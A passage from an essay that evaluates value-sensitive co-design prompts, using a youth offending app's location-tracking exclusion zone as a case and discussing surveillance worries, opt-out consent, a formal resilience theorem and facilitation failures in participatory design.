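The change makes it easy to lose track of whose idea people are discussing. Primiero and colleagues, for example, credit the exclusion zone to caseworkers in their table but to a designer in a later worked example. The difference could matter a good deal to a young person, because criticising a researcher's sketch is safer than criticising the caseworker who reports on them to a court. Organisers could write the origin of each idea on the mock-up, along with any changes they made to it. If a caseworker prefers to stay anonymous, "suggested by staff" is enough.

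### The fear of being watched

*Towards a Unified Conceptual Model for Surveillance Theories* (Barn and Barn, 2018) quotes from the workshops. The first young people to hear about the vibrating phone liked it, and one said it would be "quite useful". A later group asked whether the app would tell the youth offending team where they were. One compared it to "putting yourself on tag", meaning an electronic ankle tag, and complained that you would not know whether anyone was watching you. Some caseworkers were also uneasy, and one called parts of the app "slightly Orwellian".

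The two groups of young people may not have disagreed about privacy. The first group was responding to an alert on the young person's own phone, while the second was asking where the information goes. Barn and Barn describe the feature as an alert to the young person. Primiero and colleagues describe a version that tracks location and reports possible violations, but they don't say who receives the reports. The young person who made the comparison with a tag made the most useful request in the published extracts: "you should show us their side of the app". A mock-up of the caseworker's screen would have shown the young people where the information goes.

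Not every reaction was hostile. One young person imagined showing a police officer the app's record to disprove the officer's accusation that they had entered a forbidden area.

Barn and Barn (2018), in *Human and value sensitive aspects of mobile app design*, treat these worries about being watched as an unintended consequence of the project and interpret them through Michel Foucault's ideas about power, surveillance and government. They collected data from 140 people (79 practitioners and 61 young people) through surveys, focus groups and individual interviews. They conclude that co-design helps give the people concerned a voice, but that competing voices can lead to tension and unintended outcomes.

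The prompts should not be blamed for the surveillance problem. The idea came from a caseworker with a real difficulty, and the objection emerged in the workshops while the researchers could still change the design. No one has compared the project with one that used different prompts or none, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen story would have exposed the problem sooner. Supervision is a youth offending team's job, so a prompt can reveal the conflict over surveillance but cannot remove it. Barn and Barn acknowledge that surveillance could look like a design objective in this setting, even though the people who conceived the app did not intend it.

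Their own response was a kind of checklist, a diagram that combines theories of surveillance ranging from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon (a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching) to social media. Developers use it to identify who observes whom, why, by what action and technology, and how the observed person could resist. These would make good questions for a designer prompt. So far, though, the Barns have tried them only on data from a finished project. The categories fit that data, but the Barns haven't tested whether they would help a team notice surveillance in advance.

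### The opt-out and the claim of resilience

The workshops settled the dispute by letting young people opt out of location tracking. This is a real concession, but its value depends on what happens to those who opt out. Caseworkers supervise the young people's sentences, so if they can see who has opted out, a young person may reasonably fear that refusing will look like an admission of wrongdoing. That makes it difficult to ensure that consent is voluntary.

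Primiero and colleagues argue mathematically that value-sensitive co-design makes systems more resilient for their users. In their theory, each party has a classification that records which elements of a design satisfy which of that party's values. One map, g, translates a value v of the first party into a value g(v) of the second. Another map, h, translates an element x of the second party's design into an element h(x) of the first's. The element h(x) must satisfy v exactly when x satisfies g(v). Roughly, a proposal becomes a shared feature when maps of this kind fit together for all parties.

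For the exclusion zone, "regulation" on one side corresponds to "privacy" on the other. A text-message reminder is compatible with both. Location tracking supports regulation but conflicts with privacy, so the correspondence fails and the proposal is not a feature, though adding the opt-out restores the correspondence.

Their theorem states that a co-design space is resilient to a new proposal if and only if the proposal allows such maps with all the parties' existing classifications. But they define a resilient prompt as a feature that withstands the value-based relations of all current stakeholders, and a feature already has to fit everyone's classifications, so the theorem mostly restates the definitions. It gives a precise way to describe a value conflict, but it is not evidence that young people with the app cope better or keep using it, and the paper reports no measurements of either.

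Barn and Barn (2016), in *Integrating values into mobile software engineering*, report that they deployed and evaluated the app at three sites and were evaluating it in 12 more organisations. Later uptake is less clear. Middlesex University states in the summary of one document that 25 caseworkers in the London borough of Bromley were using the app, but in the body it reports that the pandemic had delayed full deployment there, which was rescheduled for February 2021. The document contains testimonials, including one from a manager who thought the app "could reduce further offending", but no reoffending figures.

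According to the same account, the app's lead developer took design practices from the project to a social enterprise in London, where they shaped an app for estate agents. Balbir Barn also taught value sensitive design to the enterprise's software team in India. It is unclear how much of the action-reflection model carried over, because the account mentions only value-sensitive co-design in general.

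### A recipe that changes the method

The Barns kept asking who had made each prompt and found that the answer could change. An online practitioners' summary, *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, leaves this question out. It tells participants to make a prototype or sketch and then revise it twice, first from a stakeholder's perspective and then from a user's. Yoo and colleagues used "stakeholder prompt" to mean material that stakeholders had made. The summary treats it as a prompt to think like a stakeholder, which is an understandable misreading of the term.

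The most serious loss is the first-hand knowledge in a real person's story. The recipe has turned the model into something close to switching stakeholder roles, which is a respectable technique but leaves participants to guess what a real person could have told them.

The exclusion zone alert illustrates the risk. Caseworkers who tried to redesign it from a young person's point of view might have imagined someone grateful for the warning. They would have been partly right, because the first young people they might have asked were pleased with it, but they would have been less likely to think of asking who else receives the information.

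The recipe also omits the designer prompt, including the cards' questions about long-term use or the spread of a technology to new places. Both revisions concern a person's point of view, so a team could complete them without considering what happens when everyone has the product. The recipe also contrasts stakeholders with users, although users are stakeholders in value sensitive design. A team that reads "stakeholder" as "client" or "manager" could finish both revisions without thinking about anyone who is affected by the product but never uses it.

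Its brevity is still useful, and a team can repair it with little effort by reading a real person's story aloud before one revision and drawing a card before the other. If the team has no such story, it should at least record that it guessed the stakeholder's view.

### Failures that researchers have reported

A facilitator can unintentionally decide whose ideas count. In *Facilitating Democracy*, Dahl and Svanæs (2020) examined their own conduct in three participatory design activities in health care, where patients and staff differ in knowledge, status, authority and ease with words. They distinguish having a voice, which means taking part, from having a say, which means influencing the result. A patient may speak for half the session, yet the final design may contain only the nurses' ideas. The facilitator can also skew the results afterwards, when reporting them to the rest of the design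 team.

To find such moments, Dahl and Svanæs searched transcripts and debriefing notes for events in which their own actions might have reduced the weaker group's influence. They scored each event from 1 to 3 for relevance and likely insight, reviewed the five highest-scoring events, and analysed the three most distinct. This applies Schön's reflection-on-action to the organisers instead of the participants. Organisers of an action-reflection session could check their record of changes in the same way, looking for who suggested each change and who dropped an idea after someone more powerful spoke. A colleague who was not in the room should probably do some of the checking, since facilitators may again overlook what they missed during the session.

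Another remedy is to hold separate sessions for groups of unequal power, as the Barns did when they took their mock-up from caseworkers to young people. Separate sessions help people speak but do not give them control of the outcome. Dahl and Svanæs note that budgets, management decisions and restricted access to resources also limit what participants can influence, and no facilitator can fix those within a workshop.

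Participants may also hold back criticism out of politeness. Dahl and Svanæs quote an account by Lindsay and colleagues, who worked with people with dementia to design aids for safe walking. The designers had built a warm relationship with the participants, and some participants would not criticise the designs, perhaps for fear of giving offence. They became much more willing to object when the person they regularly dealt with stressed that the devices were only prototypes and played down the work behind them. This remedy needs no extra resources, but the evidence for it is the designers' own observation, not a controlled comparison.

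Values can also get lost between the workshop and the finished software. Primiero and colleagues say that implementation loses some of what participatory design produces, and they suspect that the two sides lack a shared language. They give no example of a specific value lost this way, so the claim rests more on their experience as researchers than on measurement. A team can check for this by trying to match each concern in the workshop notes to the part of the specification that deals with it.

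Primiero and colleagues propose linking each concern to the stakeholder who raised it, the situation in which it arose and the feature it affects. For the exclusion zone, the record would link privacy to the young people, their fear of constant monitoring and the tracking function. A tester could then check that the opt-out still works in the released app. Primiero and colleagues hope that software will eventually detect such conflicts. They admit that designers may find the formal version too complex, but an extra column in the list of requirements would be enough for most teams.

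### Objections that still lack a documented case

Participants may revise a design to please the organisers, just as they may withhold criticism. For example, a participant might hear a story about privacy, infer that the organisers want more privacy, and add a password. No published account of the model documents this, but participants have an incentive to do it, especially if they are paid or depend on the organisation hosting the session. Signs would include changes that repeat the wording of the prompt or that the participant cannot explain. Organisers could keep the words "if needed" in the instructions and have someone with no stake in the project ask participants a week later which changes they would keep.

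A deeper objection is that prompts steer people towards values the prompts' makers already hold. Primiero and colleagues say that the values in such a session will typically come from a list that Friedman and her co-workers published. The three values in their feature table (privacy, autonomy and informed consent) are all on that list. The list may have shaped what the researchers recorded, or these may simply be the values that a tracking app threatens. The young person who wanted to prove a police officer wrong cared about something else, perhaps being believed, which the table doesn't include.

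A session without prompts does not seem neutral either, because the design brief already favours whoever wrote it. This justifies using prompts in general, but not any particular selection. Organisers can steer participants less by asking what worries them before showing any prompts, and by recording the answers in the participants' own words. They could also choose two stories that support opposite views, such as one by a young person who felt hunted because of an alert and one by a young person who stayed out of court because of one. If every group still arrives at the same few values, the organisers should check whether their materials led them there before concluding that everyone agrees.
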